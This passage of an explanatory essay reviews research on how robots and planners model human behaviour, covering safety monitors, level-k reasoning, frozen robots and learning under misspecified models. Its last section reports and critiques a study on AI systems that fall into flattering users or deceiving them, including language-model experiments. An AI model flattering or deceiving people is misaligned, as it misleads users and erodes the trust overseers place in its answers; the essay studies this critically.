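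The fixed values were at opposite extremes, so the experiment doesn't show how much better the method is than a well-chosen value in between. The recorded people also couldn't react to the simulated drone, which matches the method's assumption that people ignore it. That assumption is plausible for a small drone that keeps out of the way but not for a merging car. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026) speeds up the method's inference with specialised hardware.

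### Checking whether the driver is responding

Tian, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models*, extended the idea to drivers who do react. They worked on *safety monitors*, which take over from the planner when a collision is about to become unavoidable. The usual monitor allows for anything the other driver's car can physically do, which is very safe but constantly interrupts the planner.

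The new monitor first calculates how likely each of the driver's possible paths would be if she were following the robot's lead and if she were leading, using λ values of 0.1, 1 and 20. It compares these predictions with her driving over the last two seconds and updates the probability of each combination of role and λ. It then drops any future path with a predicted probability below 0.001. Finally, it runs the usual worst-case check, but only against the range of steering and acceleration in the paths that remain.

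If she is clearly giving way, few of her paths remain possible and the robot can merge close in front of her. If λ is low for both roles, she isn't playing the game in the robot's model. Nearly every path then remains possible, so the monitor goes back to the full worst-case check.

The table shows the average number of time steps the monitor spent in control per simulated run. There were 20 runs for each combination, and none ended in a collision.

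| Simulated driver | Roundabout, full check | Roundabout, adaptive check | Motorway, full check | Motorway, adaptive check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fits the model | 23.3 | 4.7 | 28.3 | 9.2 |
| Fits the model, with noise | 29.8 | 7.3 | 43.2 | 17.4 |
| Distracted, never reacts | 42.1 | 41.7 | 64.8 | 62.3 |

The monitor needs both λ and the driver's role. When Tian and colleagues removed λ and the robot inferred only the role, it collided with the distracted driver in 25% of roundabout runs. When they kept λ but assumed that the driver ignores the robot, there were no collisions, but the monitor took over for 24.7 time steps even with a cooperative driver. Under that assumption, a driver's reactions to the robot make her seem unpredictable, so the robot had no more freedom than under the full check.

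The researchers also replayed 200 recorded encounters between real drivers, treating one car in each as the robot. The adaptive check flagged fewer encounters as unsafe than the full check did. It still flagged manoeuvres that the drivers had made, so it was more cautious than they were.

The range of λ values affects what a planner can detect. The monitor's largest value is 200 times its smallest, while the anytime planner's largest is only twice its smallest. The anytime planner can therefore distinguish a careful driver from a slightly careless one, but has little ability to detect that its model doesn't apply. Even the monitor relies on early signs of trouble. A driver who gives way for two seconds and then suddenly accelerates would look like a follower until it was too late to use the full check.

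### Choosing how deeply the robot reasons

A robot can also change how deeply it reasons. The anytime planner does this when it estimates how good a situation will be beyond its planning horizon. It assumes that it will reason one level deeper than the driver, and weights the driver's possible levels by their current probabilities.

Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable and Safe Multi-Agent Coordination with Reconstructed Level-k Monte Carlo Tree Search*, choose the depth based on the traffic rather than the driver. They consider up to eight robot vehicles that reach a junction at the same time, where none has priority. If each of eight vehicles has 15 possible actions, there are about 2.6 billion combinations at every step, far too many to search.

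Level 0 here is a cautious starting path for every vehicle, not a type of driver. The planner calculates it as if the other vehicles would keep their current speed and direction. It then assigns each vehicle to level 1 or 2, depending on how close the vehicle is to a point of conflict, how dense the traffic is and how many paths cross its own. A level-1 vehicle responds to the cautious paths, and a level-2 vehicle responds to the plans of level-1 vehicles. Each vehicle considers only lower-level vehicles whose paths conflict with its own, so it has a much smaller problem to solve. The different levels also create an order of passing, whereas identical vehicles might all give way or all go.

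When four simulated vehicles turned left, none collided, while three other planners had collision rates of 11% to 18%. With eight vehicles, there were again no collisions, and 95% reached their destinations. The other planners had collision rates of 22% to 48%, and at most 65% of their vehicles arrived.

Lin and colleagues' planner has explicit constraints. It requires every planned position to be free of collisions and removes unsafe actions before evaluating them. Yet they attribute the safety to the cautious level 0, and say that it prevents collisions "without explicit constraints". They didn't test the levels and the constraints separately, so it isn't clear how much the levels contributed.

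The planner also assigns levels of reasoning instead of inferring them, and the machines it assigns them to all run the same software. Lin and colleagues leave traffic that includes people to future work. A human driver wouldn't know which level the planner had given her, so she and the robot could both reason at level 2.

### Different causes of the same behaviour

A planner that infers only k and λ has to explain everything a person does in terms of those two numbers. Suppose a level-1 driver at the narrow crossing is in a hurry, and crossing alone is worth 110 to her instead of 10. She thinks the robot is equally likely to cross or wait, so crossing is worth

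0.5 × 110 − 0.5 × 100 = 5

and she crosses. A robot that assumes crossing is worth 10 to everyone will conclude that she is probably level 2. This leads to the right plan at first, since the robot waits. But if the robot then puts on a light that makes her 60% sure it will cross, a level-2 driver with ordinary goals would wait, because crossing would now be worth 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 100 = −56. For the driver in a hurry it is worth 0.4 × 110 − 60 = −16, so she would also wait if she chose perfectly, but if her choices are noisy she is much more likely to cross. The robot could be right about what she will do today and wrong about how far it can rely on a signal tomorrow.

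More observations help only if they come from situations in which the explanations predict different behaviour. Probing can create such situations, but the planner chooses its probes to separate the types on its list. If hurried drivers aren't on the list, the probes won't be designed to detect them. Adding them slows inference, and combinations of λ and payoffs with the same product will still predict identical behaviour.

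### The robot that cannot move

A planner that lowers its confidence whenever people surprise it can end up with nowhere to go. Imagine a hall divided into 20 squares, with five people walking through it. If the robot has no idea where any of them will be next, each person has a 5% chance of being in any given square. The chance that at least one of them is there is

1 − 0.95⁵ = 23%

With a 1% limit on collision risk, the robot can't enter any square, and by the same calculation it isn't safe where it is either.

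Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause described this "freezing robot" problem in a 2010 paper on robots in dense crowds. Noise is one cause, and another is a model in which people ignore the robot. People in a crowd make room for each other, so a robot using such a model will find no way through even if it predicts their ordinary movements well. In Tian and colleagues' roundabout, when the driver was cooperative, the monitor whose model had her ignoring the robot took control about five times as often as the one that allowed for her reactions. Some of a robot's excessive caution therefore comes from errors in its model of people, and correcting them can reduce that caution without adding risk.

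The rest is a trade-off, which Fisac and colleagues describe as one between safety and "liveness", the ability to get anything done. No choice of λ removes it, because people might do almost anything with some small probability. Someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable, as Fisac and colleagues did when they set a 1% limit for their drone. MATCH, the patrol-planning algorithm, makes a different compromise by allowing larger losses from mistakes that would hurt the attacker more.

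### Learning the closest wrong model

When a planner's human model is misspecified, more data can make the planner more and more certain of a model that is wrong.

Suppose drivers wait 85% of the time, but the robot considers only two possible rates, 99% and 60%. After 100 encounters in which drivers wait 85 times, the odds are about 350,000 to 1 in favour of 60%. The robot is almost certain of a rate that is off by 25 percentage points. It has rejected 99%, which is off by only 14, because drivers who wait 99% of the time would almost never cross in 15 of 100 encounters.

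The measure of closeness that decides this is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a robot that follows plan r a fraction σ(r) of the time, the distance from the truth to model θ is

K(σ, θ) = Σᵣ σ(r) Σₕ P\*(h | r) · ln [P\*(h | r) / P_θ(h | r)]

Here P\* is people's real behaviour, P_θ is what the model predicts, and K is the distance between them. In *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo explain why Bayesian learning ends at the model with the smallest K. Each observation multiplies the odds between two models, so over many observations the odds grow or shrink exponentially, at a rate equal to the difference between the models' K values.

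The formula also contains σ, so the closest model depends on what the robot does. Its plan affects the data, the data affect which model fits best, and that model affects the next plan. This loop is stable in a *Berk-Nash equilibrium*, where the plan is best given the robot's beliefs and those beliefs are the closest fit to the data the plan produces.

In one of Esponda and Pouzo's examples, a seller with a wrong model of its customers can charge 2 or 10. Average sales are 34 at the low price and 2 at the high one, so the low price earns 68 and the high price 20. The seller believes sales follow a straight line, a − b × price, with a between 33 and 40 and b between 3 and 3.5. The true values are a = 42 and b = 4, both outside the ranges it considers.

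If the seller always charges 2, the line that fits best has a = 40 and b = 3. This line predicts sales at that price exactly, but it also predicts sales of 10 units at a price of 10, which would earn 100. So the seller raises its price. It then sells only 2 units, and every line that fits this result makes the low price look better, so the seller can't settle on either price. In the only equilibrium, it charges 10 about once in 36 times and believes that both prices earn 66.7. It keeps returning to the high price, which earns less than a third as much as the low one, and more data from the same two prices won't stop it.

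Esponda and Pouzo prove that every game in their framework has at least one such equilibrium, and that if the learners' behaviour settles down, it settles on an equilibrium. But the behaviour may never settle, and learning may never lead to some of the equilibria. The theory also leaves out how a player's actions affect the way others play later. This is a serious limitation for robots that act among people, because people may learn to block a self-driving car that keeps merging in front of them.

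The formula gives no weight to plans that the robot never tries, so a robot that always waits at the crossing can keep a wrong belief about whether drivers would give way. Occasional experiments can correct that belief if the family of models includes the right one. They don't solve the seller's problem, because the seller already tries both prices.

Learning a wrong model is sometimes harmless. In another of the paper's examples, people decide how hard to work under a tax whose rate rises with income. Those who think everyone pays one flat percentage work too much, because they mistake their average tax rate for the rate on the next pound they earn. Others also wrongly believe the rate on each extra pound is constant, but they allow for a fixed amount on top. They learn the right rate for their own income, so they work the right amount.

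A wrong model doesn't always lower λ either, since a single noisy type fitted the earlier mixture of level-1 and level-2 drivers perfectly. More flexible models, such as neural networks trained on driving data, can also fail on behaviour their data don't cover.

### Epistemic traps

*Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) applies this theory to AI systems that learn what people approve of. It uses a later version, also by Esponda and Pouzo, that covers behaviour which never settles. That version's general theorems identify which actions a Bayesian learner with a misspecified model can keep returning to. The paper's own theorems are about two small models with two actions each.

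In the first, a system either agrees with a user's mistaken opinion or corrects it, and the user approves or disapproves. The system believes that agreement wins approval with probability θ and correction with probability 1 − θ. It can't represent a user who likes both, so it treats every sign that the user likes agreement as evidence that the user dislikes correction.

Suppose users approve of 60% of agreeable answers and 90% of honest ones. A system that starts by agreeing estimates θ at 0.6 and predicts that honest answers would win approval only 40% of the time, so it keeps agreeing. A system that starts by being honest estimates θ at 0.1 and stays honest. If the approval rates are instead 30% for agreeable answers and 40% for honest ones, the system keeps switching, because giving either kind of answer leads it to expect more approval for the other. Honesty is the only stable outcome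 when users approve of more than half of honest answers and fewer than half of agreeable ones. A system with a correct model would choose honesty whenever users approved of honest answers more often than agreeable ones.

In the second model, a system chooses between deception and honesty. Successful deception is worth 100, being caught −100 and honesty 10, so deception has the higher expected value if the chance of being caught is below 45%. A system that can't believe this chance is above 10% will keep deceiving people even if they catch it every time. The theorem is correct, but it comes close to assuming its conclusion. A robot that can't believe there is more than a 5% chance of a driver crossing would likewise keep crossing at the narrow junction after any number of collisions.

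Xu and colleagues make much stronger claims about real systems, calling flattery, made-up facts and deception in language models "structural necessities" that follow from misspecification. That would be true only if language models learned roughly as the theorems assume, with beliefs as restricted as those in the examples.

Their evidence comes from six models, including GPT-5 Nano and DeepSeek-V3.2. Each model chose between agreement and honesty 50 times in a row, with its last ten choices and their results in the prompt. The results largely matched the theory. Models were almost always honest when only honesty was usually approved, varied a great deal when both answers were usually approved, and switched most often when neither was. But a system that repeated an answer after approval and changed it after disapproval would produce a similar pattern without any belief about θ. The models'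 parameters also stayed fixed, so the experiment doesn't show that training creates these traps.

In the deception test, the prompt told the models what risk of being caught to expect. Models told to expect a very low risk deceived almost every time, even when the real risk was close to 100%. Those told to expect a very high risk almost never deceived, even when the real risk was zero. This shows that an instruction can outweigh ten rounds of contrary evidence, but not what the models would have believed without the instruction.

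Xu and colleagues recommend designing systems that cannot form the beliefs that would justify unsafe actions. That makes sense for deception, where nothing is lost if the system is too pessimistic to try it. But the same restriction can hold up a robot that has to move among people. If the robot can never believe that a driver will give way, it will never collide with her by crossing, but it will also wait for her every time, whatever it has seen her do.
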